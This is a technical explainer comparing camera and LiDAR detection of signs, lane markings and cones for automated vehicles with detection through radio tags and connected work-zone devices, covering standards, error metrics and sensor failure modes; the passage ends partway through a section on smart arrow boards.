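# Detecting traffic control devices for automated vehicles: cameras and LiDAR compared with tagged and connected devices

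## What has to be detected, and the two ways of doing it

Traffic control devices are the signs, signals, road markings, cones and similar objects that regulate, warn or guide people on the road. Human drivers find them by eye. In an automated vehicle, software handles at least part of the steering, braking or speed control. The vehicle can either sense the devices with its own cameras and laser scanners or receive a message that describes them. The difference in reliability between these two methods matters most at roadworks, where the layout can change within hours.

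In the United States, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets the rules for these devices, and all the states have adopted it in some form. The current version is the 11th edition of December 2023, with minor corrections that took effect in March 2026 under the Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026). The manual's opening part, the Federal Highway Administration's *Part 1 General* (2023), defines a device as something that uses color, shape, symbols, words, sound or touch mainly to convey a regulatory, warning or guidance message. A curb or a speed hump does not count because it restricts vehicles physically. The same part lists driving automation systems, alongside human drivers, among the users a device can be aimed at.

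### Three devices and what a vehicle must learn about them

A speed limit sign, a lane line and a row of cones closing a lane illustrate most of the difficulties of detection. For each, the vehicle must determine whether a device is present, what it means, where it is, whether it applies to this vehicle in this lane, and whether it is in force now. Software can correctly detect that a device is present and still be wrong about the other four.

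An automated vehicle must detect a speed limit sign, read its number, and work out what the number means and whether it applies to the vehicle. The Federal Highway Administration requires a sign wherever a posted limit changes, so a vehicle that misses one keeps using the old limit until something else corrects it. A number on a plaque under a warning sign is only an advisory speed. A sign assembly may show up to three limits, some of them for trucks or buses only, and a separate plaque may give a lower limit at night. The number on a variable sign changes with traffic and weather. Two parallel roads, or two lanes of one road, can also have different limits, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Part 5 Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* advises agencies to make clear which lane or road each sign governs.

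Even a perfect sign reader would miss some speed limits, because no sign shows them. State law sets default limits for whole classes of road, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, notes that local policy may be to post few signs or none where these defaults apply.

A lane line is white and separates traffic moving in the same direction. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Part 3 Markings* (2023), a broken line permits crossing, a solid line discourages it, and a dotted lane line warns that the lane's function changes ahead. A line's position matters more than a sign's because the vehicle may steer by the line continuously. The recommended pattern for a broken line is 10 feet of paint followed by a 30-foot gap, so three quarters of its length has no paint to detect.

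At night, a line's visibility depends on its retroreflectivity, the degree to which it sends light from headlights back towards the vehicle. Agencies must have a method for maintaining a retroreflectivity of at least 50 millicandelas per square meter per lux on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. They may exempt roads that carry fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day. Often the hardest thing to determine about a lane line is whether it is still in force, because the old line may remain visible beside the new one after a temporary change of layout. The manual requires crews to remove inapplicable lines as soon as practicable, and Part 5 specifically identifies half-removed lines and scarred pavement as a cause of incorrect positioning by automated vehicles.

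Cones are channelizing devices, a group that also includes barrels and panels, which workers place in a row to steer traffic away from a closed area. A single cone carries almost no information compared with the row, especially its slanted section, the taper, which moves traffic out of the closing lane. The manual's chapter on these devices, *Part 6K TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (TTC stands for temporary traffic control), advises a maximum spacing in the taper, in feet, equal to the speed limit in miles per hour. Iowa DOT, the state's transportation department, gives the example of a 55 mph road with devices 55 feet apart. At that spacing, a vehicle driving at the limit passes a cone about every 0.7 seconds. If its software misses one cone, the apparent gap in the row doubles to 110 feet. The vehicle also has to distinguish a row that closes its lane from cones that a crew has left on the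 shoulder.

### Two channels and a map

Vision-based detection means finding and identifying a device from the vehicle's own camera or LiDAR data. LiDAR sends out laser pulses, measures the distance and strength of each reflection, and returns a cloud of points. Dehman and Farooq (2021), in *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?*, also class LiDAR as vision-based. Both sensors work on ordinary signs, paint and plastic, with no electronics in the device.

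In communication-based detection, a vehicle learns of a traffic control device from a message. The message may come from the device itself, if it has a tag or transmitter, from a roadside unit (a fixed or portable radio that broadcasts road information to passing vehicles), or from a data feed over a mobile network. A connected device is a traffic control device with electronics that report its identity, position or status. Radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks is called V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything". The US manual uses the narrower term V2I, "vehicle-to-infrastructure".

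A camera shows what is currently at the roadside, and software has to infer what it means. A message can state the meaning directly ("lane closed", "limit 45"), but the vehicle then depends on the sender's record being current and must still determine whether the message applies to its lane.

A digital map stores information about where devices were when someone last surveyed or updated the road. It is separate from both channels but can support either. A vision system can take the speed limit from the map where there is no sign, and can check doubtful readings against it. A receiver can use the same map to match an incoming message to a road and a lane. Many speed assistance systems already combine mapped limits with sign recognition. An operator can also update a map over the air, which blurs the line between the map and communication. It is sensible to treat the update itself, such as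 a data feed reporting a new closure, as communication, and the information already stored in the vehicle as the map.

How reliable a map is depends on how quickly the road changes. A permanent speed limit may stay the same for years. Dehman and Farooq warn that vehicles cannot rely on maps alone at work zones, because some last only days or hours and the map may not be updated in time. They therefore call detecting the devices themselves indispensable there.

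### What a mistake costs, and how to count it

A miss occurs when the vehicle fails to detect a device that is present. A false detection occurs when it reports a device that is absent or does not apply to its lane. For example, a vehicle that stays on the freeway but reports the exit ramp's speed limit has made a false detection, even though it read the sign correctly.

How serious either mistake is depends on who is driving. Driver assistance helps with one or more tasks while a person remains responsible for the rest. A missed sign has mild consequences in intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the current limit using a camera, a map or both. The display is wrong, but a driver who saw the sign can disregard it. At the higher levels of automation, on a scale from Level 1 to Level 5, software performs the whole driving task, at least under the conditions it was designed for.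 If a driverless car misses a lane closure, nobody on board is responsible for noticing.

Systems that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person fall in between, and the person may be less of a safeguard than they seem. Dehman and Farooq cite an experiment by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. At 55 mph, a car travels roughly 800 to 1,200 feet before the driver resumes control, so the handover comes too late if the software recognizes a taper only when it is close.

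False detections are also a problem for assistance systems, because a driver who gets wrong speed limits often enough may switch the system off and lose the benefit of its correct detections.

Researchers report accuracy in at least three ways that are not interchangeable. One is per-frame accuracy, the share of camera images that the software handles correctly. Suppose a vehicle passes ten signs and each is in view for 90 frames. One detector finds every sign in 81 of its 90 frames. Another finds nine signs in all their frames and the tenth in none. Both score 90% per frame, but the first has detected every sign and the second has missed one.

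Accuracy by distance is the share of the route over which the vehicle has the right information. Event-based accuracy is the share of devices, or of changes of rule, that it handles correctly. The two measures can differ. Suppose a 100 km drive has 50 changes of speed limit. The system misses 5 of them, and each time it shows the wrong limit for 0.4 km before a later sign or the map corrects it. It shows the wrong limit for 2 km in total, so accuracy by distance is 98%, while event-based accuracy is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

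The relation is simple enough to write down. If there are *n* changes per kilometer, the system misses a share *m* of them, and each mistake lasts *d* kilometers on average, then, with no other errors:

- accuracy by distance = 1 − *n* × *m* × *d*
- accuracy by event = 1 − *m*

In the example, *n* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.4. On a quieter road with only 10 changes in 100 km, the same system's accuracy by distance rises to 99.6%, although it still misses one change in ten. Accuracy by distance therefore overstates how well any system detects changes on roads that have few of them.

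The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports that European Union rules assess speed assistance by distance. It also reports that the British testing body Thatcham Research, which has run its own road tests, prefers to score events because the distance measure can overlook the moments when limits change. The event measure seems better for judging detection, since a device typically matters at a particular place. However, it counts a mistake lasting 100 meters the same as one lasting 10 km, and testers have to decide how late a detection can come before it counts as a miss. They also have to count false detections between events separately.

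### The claim in favor of communication

Dehman and Farooq's review, the usual starting point for comparing the channels, divides detection at work zones into camera-based, LiDAR-based and communication-based methods. According to the review, cameras lack a standard library of devices that holds everywhere, their performance varies with road, weather and light, and they tend to pick up signs that belong to another road. LiDAR copes better with changing light but is sensitive to the angle at which a sign stands, the review finds. It concludes that communication "appears more reliable" for connected and automated vehicles at work zones, because a message discards irrelevant devices, eliminates the chance of false detection, and can be tailored to the site in its content and timing. Dehman and Farooq add that nobody had yet assessed whether connected devices are worth their cost.

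The evidence for this judgment was thin. It consisted of a few prototypes, mainly three systems that put radio tags on signs, and the observation that connected cones and barrels were already on the market. The passage cites no trial that compared how many of the same devices a camera and a tag system each missed. There was also little literature to draw on. Dehman and Farooq searched a database of more than 1.25 million transport research records and found only 12 on connected and automated vehicles at work zones.

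The claim "appears more reliable" is hedged and may well be right for some devices. The claim about false detection is much stronger, and the review itself contains a reason to doubt it. Dehman and Farooq explain that the designers of earlier work-zone systems had to define a region around the road and program vehicles outside it to drop the radio message, because vehicles on parallel and crossing roads could receive it too. So a message avoids false detections only if that filter works and the device is still where the message places it.

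The official American position is more cautious. The 11th edition of the manual added Part 5, and the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes that edition as the first US regulatory standards document with guidance on preparing roads for automated vehicles. Part 5 requires very little of agencies. Most of it is advice for those that want to accommodate such vehicles, and it leaves standardizing digital infrastructure outside the manual's scope.

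According to the Federal Highway Administration, driving automation systems tolerate little variation in the appearance and placement of traffic control devices and have a limited ability to fill in missing cues. It therefore advises agencies to apply devices uniformly, repair or replace worn ones promptly, plan temporary layouts in advance and remove devices that no longer serve a purpose. Lane lines should be at least 6 inches wide, where the general rule allows 4, and have contrast markings on pale pavement. Cones should have wider reflective material or closer spacing to help sensors at night and in bad weather. Most of these measures would also help human drivers, which makes them easier to justify while there are few automated vehicles.

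Part 5 describes communication only as something that "can complement" the vehicle's own recognition. It uses the phrase for traffic signals, rail crossings and temporary work zones, but not for speed limit signs or lane lines. This is not a finding against Dehman and Farooq, since Part 5 does not compare the error rates of the two channels, but it does give messages a smaller role than they do. At a work zone, the message is meant to communicate that the zone is there, and Part 5 does not mention using it to locate individual cones.

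## How cameras and LiDAR detect signs, markings and cones

A vehicle's cameras and LiDAR detect traffic control devices by the light that comes off them. A camera uses the light that falls on the scene, while LiDAR emits its own. Many failures of vision-based detection occur because the device returns too little light, returns more than the sensor can measure, or is blocked by an object such as a truck. In other cases, the sensor captures the device clearly but the software assigns it to the wrong road or lane.

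### Following a sign through a camera system

Camera detection begins with exposure, the time the camera spends collecting light for one image. If the sun is behind a speed limit sign, the camera sets a short exposure to suit the bright sky, and the shaded face of the sign comes out almost black. At night, headlights on the retroreflective face can turn the whole sign white, including the digits. Cameras also need a moment to regain contrast after an abrupt change in light, according to *Road Infrastructure Challenges Faced by Automated Driving* (2022), a review of how sensors handle signs and markings.

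Software then searches the image for signs. Older programs looked for typical colors and shapes. Current ones mostly use neural networks, which learn from labeled images and return a box around each possible sign, with a score for how likely it is to be one. Developers choose the score above which a box counts as a sign. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false detections. Another part of the network, or a second network, then classifies the sign. Stop and yield signs are easier to classify because their shapes are distinctive, whereas speed limit signs require the software to tell one number from another.

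Signs also look different from country to country. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, trained a detector on data from drives in 14 European countries. It did worse on a worldwide dataset from their employer, the chip company Qualcomm, even though the sensors were the same.

The distance at which all this works depends on how many pixels the sign covers. A sign of width *W* at distance *Z* has a width in the image of

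*w* = *f* × *W* / *Z*

pixels, where *f* is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, used a 12 mm lens and pixels 5.86 micrometers wide, which makes *f* about 2,050. With *f* at 2,000, a sign 0.75 m wide covers 20 pixels at 75 m. That is roughly the minimum width for recognition, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Cat's eye retro-reflectors extend the range of lane detection* (2019), a summary of a presentation on vehicle cameras. A car at 70 mph covers the 75 m in 2.4 seconds.

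That range may be enough for a speed limit sign, since the limit starts at the sign. It leaves little margin for a stop sign on a 55 mph road, where braking gently to a stop, at 3 m/s², takes about 100 m. A lens with twice the focal length would double the range but roughly halve the field of view, so a roadside sign would leave the picture sooner. Lazar and colleagues aim to detect signs at 200 m, where they may cover only 10 by 10 pixels. At that size, the software may detect a sign but have too few pixels to read a two-digit number on it.

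As a vehicle approaches a sign, the sign covers more pixels in the camera image but also blurs more. If the vehicle is traveling at 70 mph and the sign stands 6 m to the side of the camera's path, the sign's image moves sideways at about 67 pixels per second when the sign is 75 m ahead and about 940 pixels per second when it is 20 m ahead. A 10-millisecond night exposure then smears the image by less than one pixel at 75 m and by more than nine pixels at 20 m.

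Because single images are unreliable, the software tracks each box from frame to frame, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the box will be in the next image and corrects the prediction when the new detection arrives. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) gives four frames as the usual tracking period. Standard trackers assume that objects cross the image at a constant speed, which is badly wrong for signs. The sign in the example grows from 20 pixels at 75 m to 40 at 37.5 m and 75 at 20 m. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two filters in parallel, one that allows for acceleration and one that also allows the acceleration to change.

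Tracking a sign across frames can make up for a miss in one blurred frame, but it helps much less when the cause persists. A camera system running at 35 frames a second processes 84 frames in 2.4 seconds, but mud on the sign or low sun behind it may spoil all of them in the same way.

The software then estimates where the sign is. A single image gives the sign's direction but not its distance, because a sign that spans 20 pixels could be a 0.6 m sign at 60 m, a 0.75 m sign at 75 m or a 0.9 m sign at 90 m. If the software has the sign's standard size, it can solve the formula above for *Z*. *Monocular Vision based Crowdsourced 3D Traffic Sign Positioning with Unknown Camera Intrinsics* (2020) cites an earlier system that used known sizes and mounting heights and was accurate to 1 m. Alternatively, the software can triangulate by combining the sign's direction in several frames with the car's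 movement. *Crowdsourced 3D Mapping* (2020) describes this for signs, using GPS to measure the movement, and *An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) extends it to lane lines. Triangulation is imprecise at long range, because the direction to a sign 6 m to the side changes by only about two degrees as the car approaches from 75 to 50 m. Yeong, Velasco-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor and Sensor Fusion Technology in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that lens distortion shifts estimated positions, so engineers have to calibrate each camera.

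Finally, the software has to determine whether the sign applies to the vehicle. Lazar and colleagues use a series of filters, first discarding signs that are not on or near the drivable area, based on the lane geometry in a map, and then those that are more than 100 m away or seen from behind. A classifier then checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's path. Each filter can also remove a valid sign. For example, if the map lacks a new ramp, the software may discard a sign beside it.

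An accurate position estimate is important at an exit ramp because the ramp's speed limit sign may stand only a few meters from the through lane, and the maps in basic driver assistance are accurate only to several meters. Signs on the backs of trucks and buses also cause errors, since the camera may read them correctly although they do not apply to the car behind. Tracking could help identify these signs, because a sign on a moving truck does not approach the way a fixed sign does. Some systems also keep a sign in memory after it leaves the picture.

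### Electronic signs and flicker

Variable speed limit signs and work-zone message boards can appear blank to a camera, which doesn't happen with printed signs. Their LEDs switch on and off faster than the eye can follow, and the electronics set the brightness by changing the share of time the LEDs are on. In daylight, a camera may expose each image for less than one on-off cycle and miss the lit phase. If the LEDs flash 100 times a second and stay on for 2.5 of every 10 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond exposure catches at least some of the lit phase in 35% of images, and the sign appears blank in the other 65%.

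Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which captures the image row by row. Different rows record different phases of the flashing, so a digit can lose its upper half. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes boards that appear with missing segments or cut-off words for this reason. A longer exposure would span the dark phases but overexpose the rest of a daylight scene.

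To filter out flicker, the software waits for readings to agree across frames. It must follow a speed limit sign for at least 15 frames and get the same number in 80% of them. For message boards, it collects text over several frames and looks for digits near words such as "speed limit" or "MPH". The system runs at about 15 frames a second, so the 15-frame rule takes about a second, during which a vehicle at 55 mph travels about 25 m. This delay uses up part of the already short time available to read the sign. An earlier multi-frame method was accurate but produced only about one reading every two seconds.

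### Lane lines and contrast

A lane line gives software little to detect beyond two parallel edges, and it covers few pixels at a distance. With the same camera, a 6-inch line is 4 pixels wide at 75 m. Perspective shortens its length even more. If the camera is 1.3 m above the road, a 10-foot dash covers about 17 rows of pixels at 20 m but only one or two at 75 m. The gaps between dashes shrink too, which probably explains a warning in the U.S. Department of Transportation summary that software can mistake very long dashes for a solid line.

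Classical software detects the edges directly. A Sobel filter calculates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and the Canny algorithm thins the result to narrow edges and keeps those above a threshold. A further step, such as the Hough transform, finds the straight line that passes through the most edge pixels. A Kalman filter then tracks the line from one image to the next.

Newer systems use learned segmentation, in which a neural network labels every pixel as part of a line or not. The network can use the surroundings, such as the edge of the road or the dashes before and after a faded one, to bridge gaps where an edge filter fails. However, it is harder to tell which features the network relied on.

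Both methods work better when the line is much brighter than the road. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measure this with the Michelson contrast,

*C* = (*L*m − *L*b) / (*L*m + *L*b)

where *L*m is the brightness of the marking and *L*b that of the road beside it. *C* lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means a line darker than the road. Other researchers use the Weber contrast, (*L*m − *L*b) / *L*b, or a plain ratio. A line three times as bright as the road has a ratio of 3 to 1, a Weber contrast of 2 and a Michelson contrast of 0.5. Two targets that appear in the literature, a ratio of 3 to 1 and a Weber contrast above 2, are therefore the same target in different units.

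The following example, in arbitrary units of brightness, shows how common problems change the terms.

| Condition | *L*m | *L*b | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, sound paint | 30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Half the paint worn away | 20 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Water over the line at night | 12 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Glare that adds 80 to both | 110 | 90 | 0.10 |
| Leftover line beside the new one | 18 | 10 | 0.29 |

Wear lowers *L*m because bare asphalt shows through the paint. Water also lowers it at night. Markings look bright in headlights because tiny glass beads in their surface send the light back. Water bends light differently from air, so according to *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019), a conventional marking under water reflects much of the light away from the camera. Structured markings have a raised texture that drains water and keeps more of the beads working.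 Water can also raise or lower *L*b, because wet asphalt looks darker but reflects lamps and bright signs.

Glare lowers the contrast between a lane line and the pavement in a camera image, even though the line itself has not changed. Light from a low sun or oncoming headlights scatters in the windshield and lens and adds about the same amount to the brightness of both. Contrast is the difference between the two brightnesses divided by their sum, and glare increases the sum while leaving the difference about the same.

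Certad and colleagues measured these effects on a closed course in Austria with a rain simulator. *C* was 0.55 to 0.66 on a dry road at night, about 0.2 on a dry road by day, 0.06 to 0.09 in simulated rain by day, and 0.02 to 0.08 with glare on a wet road. They found no single minimum value of *C* that the lane software needed. On a dry road by day, the lines were only about one and a half times as bright as the road, yet the software still found most of them, so the target of 3 to 1 looks more like a comfortable margin than a limit. The paper recommends making structured markings mandatory, and two of its four authors work for a maker of marking materials.

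A leftover line can cause trouble even when the correct line has perfect contrast, because it adds a second pair of edges. Even the dark scar left by removing a line can do this. Tar seams can also look like lane lines in low sun or on wet roads at night. Biermeier and colleagues photographed one motorway scene in several conditions and found false edges at an asphalt patch by day and at the reflection of a traffic sign on a wet night. The patch was invisible in the dark, and the reflection appeared only when the road was wet, so an inspection in one condition reveals little about another. To choose between two clear lines, the software needs another clue, such as a row of cones, the path of other cars or a special color like the yellow of the temporary lines on the German motorway.

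### How LiDAR detects shape and reflection

LiDAR times its pulses, so an echo that returns after 667 nanoseconds comes from a surface 100 m away. Software can search the resulting cloud of points for a device by its shape, the strength (intensity) of its echoes, or both.

Shape is the natural cue for a cone. *AMZ Driverless* (2019), an account of a student-built racing car that drives itself around a track marked out with cones, sets out one method. The program fits a surface to the lowest points and removes them as ground. It groups the remaining points into clusters and restores any nearby points that it removed by mistake. Then it checks whether each cluster has about as many points as a cone would have at that distance. For small angles the expected number is

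*E* = ½ × (*h* / *d*α) × (*w* / *d*β)

where *h* and *w* are the height and width of the cone, *d* is its distance, and α and β are the vertical and horizontal angles between neighboring beams, in radians. The factor of one half reflects the cone's triangular outline.

Suppose a LiDAR's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. At 30 m, the beams land about 5 cm and 10 cm apart, and a cone 0.7 m high and 0.4 m wide at the base returns about 25 points. At 100 m, the cone returns only about two, because the number of points falls with the square of the distance. Two points could equally well come from a post or a weed.

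These are averages. *Cone Detection using a Combination of LiDAR and Vision-based Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a cone can lie between two scan lines and disappear for a time. That project's coarse sensor returned fewer than three points from a cone more than 7.33 m away. Combining several scans gives more points, but the software must correct for the car's movement, which is about 2.5 m per scan at 55 mph and ten scans a second. The racing team found that uncorrected movement can produce ghost cones even within one scan.

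Signs stand out in LiDAR data because their retroreflective sheeting returns a laser pulse to the sensor, just as it returns headlight beams to a driver. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) notes that points on a street sign are generally much brighter than their surroundings. The strength of the returned pulse depends on distance and on the angle at which the beam meets the sign, so *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) corrects for each separately before comparing readings. The effect of beam angle also explains the sensitivity to a sign's angle that Dehman and Farooq report.

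LiDAR can locate a sign panel much more easily than it can read it. At 75 m, the beams in the example land 13 cm apart in one direction and 26 cm apart in the other, so a sign 0.75 m square receives about 16 points. The same sign covers 400 pixels in the camera image. The strokes of the digits are only a few centimeters wide, so they fall between the beams. LiDAR also measures at one infrared wavelength, so it cannot distinguish a red border from a white face by color.

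A strong reflector can also give the sensor too much light. Many newer LiDAR units count single photons, and after each one the detector element switches off for several nanoseconds. Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, explain that in a very bright echo the detector registers the first photons and misses those that follow. The echo then seems weaker than it is, and the reflector slightly closer. *VisionSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating robot sensors, describes this effect with a retroreflective stop sign in a laboratory. The sensor could not detect light for about 11 nanoseconds after each photon, long enough for light to travel 1.65 m and back.

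Some of the excess light also bounces between the lens, the housing and the detector and lands on neighboring pixels. The software then registers false surfaces at about the same distance as the sign, an effect called blooming. According to Gump and colleagues, blooming can create a phantom wall below an overhead sign and make a car brake, or hide a child standing under a stop sign. Cones and safety vests also reflect strongly, so a work zone contains many sources of blooming.

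Older spinning sensors largely avoided blooming. The Velodyne HDL-64E, for example, fired only one detector in each optical group at a time, so stray light was unlikely to register on other detectors. Many widely used datasets come from such sensors and contain little blooming, so good results on those datasets may not carry over to the compact sensors now replacing the spinning ones. Gump and colleagues partly correct for blooming by measuring how light spreads inside a particular sensor, calculating how much stray light each echo should contain, and favoring the echoes that clearly exceed that amount.

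Lane lines have no height, so LiDAR can separate them from the road only by the intensity of the reflected light. Sunlight and shadow affect LiDAR less than they affect a camera, but beam spacing is a bigger problem because the beams meet the road at a shallow angle. For a sensor 1.8 m above the road, neighboring rows of points are about 0.9 m apart at 30 m and 5.5 m apart at 75 m. At 75 m, a 10-foot (3 m) dash can lie entirely between two rows.

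Water can make a painted line disappear from the LiDAR data altogether. A beam from the same sensor meets the road 30 m ahead at an angle of about 3.4 degrees. The standard equations for reflection imply that, at this angle, a smooth film of water reflects roughly 70% of the light away from the sensor before it reaches the paint. The returning light loses a similar share at the surface, which leaves at most a tenth of the dry echo. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) and *Robo3D* (2023) both model wet ground in this way and weaken the echoes according to the depth of the water. In *Robo3D*, a point disappears once its echo falls below the sensor's background noise.

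Tests on real roads fit the theory. *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) reports that, in a trial in rain, the sensor could not detect a road under a layer of water at all. On the German motorway, the average Weber contrast of flat white lines in the LiDAR data fell from 3.19 on a dry night to 0.67 on a wet one, and the contrast was no longer related to how retroreflective the lines were.

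### Combining cameras and LiDAR

Cameras and LiDAR complement each other well on signs, since LiDAR supplies the position and the camera supplies the text. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor produces a list of objects, and another program merges the lists. One sensor can then fail without disabling the other. But a faint smudge in the image and three bright points in the LiDAR point cloud may each fall below the detection threshold and never reach the merged list. In early fusion, one network receives the data from both sensors and can combine such weak evidence.

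Early fusion depends on knowing which pixel each laser point belongs to. If one sensor has shifted by half a degree, the points move by about 17 pixels in the example camera, almost the whole width of the sign at 75 m. Lazar and colleagues had this problem with their first design, which was meant to locate each sign in three dimensions. Calibration errors of less than a degree, or timing errors of milliseconds, moved the laser points off the sign in the image. Beyond 100 m, each sign had only a handful of points anyway.

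Their second design searches mainly in the image. It accumulates laser points over several scans and converts them into maps of distance and intensity, which the network uses to shift its attention towards nearby areas that reflect strongly. It also checks whether those areas are flat, because metal barriers reflect strongly too. The back of a sign returns little laser light, so the program can also use intensity to correct cases where the camera detects the back of a sign as a front.

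Fusion does little about occlusion because both sensors are on the same car and look along nearly the same line. A truck in the next lane hides a roadside sign from both. When the car draws level with the back of a long trailer, the driver and the sensors may all be unable to see the sign for most of the approach. Lazar and colleagues have the software estimate, in five steps, how much of each sign is covered. The vehicle can then avoid trusting an unreliable reading, but it still can't recover the missing number.

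Even when LiDAR locates a sign to within centimeters, the software must still determine which road the sign applies to. To rule out a frontage road sign for the freeway, it needs a map or has to interpret the sign's wording and arrows. On a wet night, cameras and LiDAR can both lose the same lane line for related reasons, so using both adds less protection than it would if they failed independently.

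### Reading a row of cones

Software can detect every cone in a taper without recognizing that the lane is closed. If it treats the cones as separate obstacles 55 feet apart, its route planner may find a path between two of them into the work area. The software has to join the cones into a boundary that the car must not cross, even through the gaps.

The racing car in *AMZ Driverless* finds its path by connecting neighboring cones and treating the midpoints between them as possible points on the path. It then scores many candidate paths by their shape, the competition's rules and how certain it is of each cone's color and position. The rules help a great deal because they require blue cones on the left edge and yellow ones on the right, at most 5 m between cones along an edge, and a track at least 3 m wide. A lane closure often has a single row of orange cones more than 15 m apart, and their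 color doesn't show which side is open.

To bridge one missed cone in a 55 mph taper, the software must join cones that are 110 feet apart. At that distance, it may also join two separate rows and treat an opening that the crew left for an exit ramp as closed. The direction of a row is also hard to determine. In a taper that closes a 12-foot lane over 660 feet, each cone stands only about a foot farther into the lane than the last. If the software misplaces one of the first two cones by a foot, the taper can look like a row parallel to the lane, and the car may not recognize the closure until it has detected several more cones.

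### End-to-end and vision-language models

Some driving models from 2025 and 2026 no longer follow these steps separately. An end-to-end model is a network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking. It may learn from recorded driving that cars move over beside a row of cones, without producing a list of cones. In principle, this helps with treating a row of cones as a boundary, because the model learns what the whole row means for the car's path. However, a distant sign still covers few pixels in the camera image, and water on the road can still obscure a lane marking.

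Vision-language models, which process images together with text, can in principle interpret an unusual message board or a worker's handwritten sign that no classifier has a category for. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues use a simpler kind that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Their detector looks for four groups of objects, including signs, channelizing devices, construction vehicles and workers, and averages the highest score from each group. If the average is above 0.45, it also compares the image with the phrase "active construction site" and combines the two scores with weights of 60% and 40%.

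The language step can therefore suppress a false detection, but it cannot correct a complete miss, because it never runs when the detector has found too little. Taken literally, the published formula also makes a work zone hard to detect when only signs and cones are in view. The detector's average then cannot exceed 0.5, and the combined score reaches the 0.70 threshold for entering a work zone only if both groups and the phrase match perfectly.

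For older systems, a tester can compare the list of detected devices with a list of the devices on the road and count the misses. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of detected devices. Some developers train an extra output that reports signs or lane lines, but the model might report a sign correctly without using it in planning, or respond to a sign it does not report. Similarly, a vision-language model's written explanation may not match what determined the steering.

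That leaves the car's behavior, which can have causes other than the device. Suppose a car slows down at 90% of work-zone signs, but also at 70% of the same places with the signs removed, because the traffic ahead is slowing. The signs then account for only 20 percentage points, and a tester who had only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the car detects them. To isolate the effect of a device, testers need to run the same scene with and without it, which is practical in simulation and on a test track but very difficult on a public road.

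## How a tagged or connected device makes itself known

A radio message can get through darkness, glare and mud that would hide a sign from a camera. But it helps only if someone has equipped the device, kept its information up to date and recorded its position accurately enough to match it to the right lane. Designs for communication-based detection differ mainly in whether they keep this information in the device itself, in a nearby transmitter or in an agency's records. That choice determines who has to update the information when the road layout changes.

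### Tags and beacons that hold their own information

A passive radio tag is a chip and an antenna with no battery. A reader on the vehicle sends radio waves that power the chip, and the chip returns its data by varying how strongly the antenna reflects them. Because the reader has to supply the power, the range is usually no more than about 10 m. If the tag stands 3 m to the side of the vehicle's path, the reader is within range for about 19 m, or 0.6 seconds at 70 mph. That is enough time to read a speed limit, which takes effect at the sign. The vehicle needs much earlier notice of a lane closure, so a crew would have to put the tag well ahead of the taper.

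A Bluetooth beacon runs on a battery and broadcasts a short packet several times a second, typically over tens of meters, which ordinary phones can receive. The basic packet holds 31 bytes of data, enough for an identity number or a speed limit but not for the outline of a work zone. Receivers can estimate the distance to a beacon from its signal strength, but reflections from vehicles and barriers make the estimate too rough to show which lane the beacon is in.

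A short range is an advantage for chips in raised pavement markers, the small blocks that some agencies fix along lane lines. A reader under the car with a range of about a meter detects only the markers beside its own lane, with no need for satellite positioning. But each line needs 132 chips per mile if there is a marker every 40 feet, the length of a dash and its gap, and snowplows can tear the markers off.

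A radar-readable reflector needs no battery, and many cars need no new receiver to read it because they already have radar. Three metal plates that meet at right angles send a radar beam back towards its source, and a designer can arrange several of these reflectors so that their echoes form a simple code. Radar works in fog and darkness but needs a fairly clear path to the reflector. It also resolves fine detail poorly, so the code has to be short.

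Sign makers can also print a code on a sign that drivers do not notice but an infrared camera can read. The code counts as a tag because it identifies the sign directly, so the software does not have to interpret the sign's design. But the vehicle still needs a camera with a clear view. A truck that blocks the sign also blocks the code, so this kind of tag adds little protection against the failures of vision-based detection.

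All these designs work without a network, and the information moves with the device. However, an ordinary tag does not detect whether its sign is in force. When work stops for the day, a crew may cover a temporary speed limit sign or turn it away from traffic. The tag still transmits the limit, even though drivers and cameras can no longer see it.

### Devices that report to somewhere else

Other connected devices send data to a computer elsewhere, which turns it into a message for vehicles. The National Academies' *Uses of Smart Work Zone Devices for Work Zone Data Feeds* (2025) describes several American versions. The most common is the smart arrow board, a connected form of the lighted panel that directs traffic out of a closed lane. It transmits its location, orientation and the arrow pattern it displays. Some boards also send their speed, which helps software recognize a board left on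 while a crew tows it to another site. The extra electronics cost a few hundred dollars, and a technician can add them to an existing board in 60 to 75 minutes.

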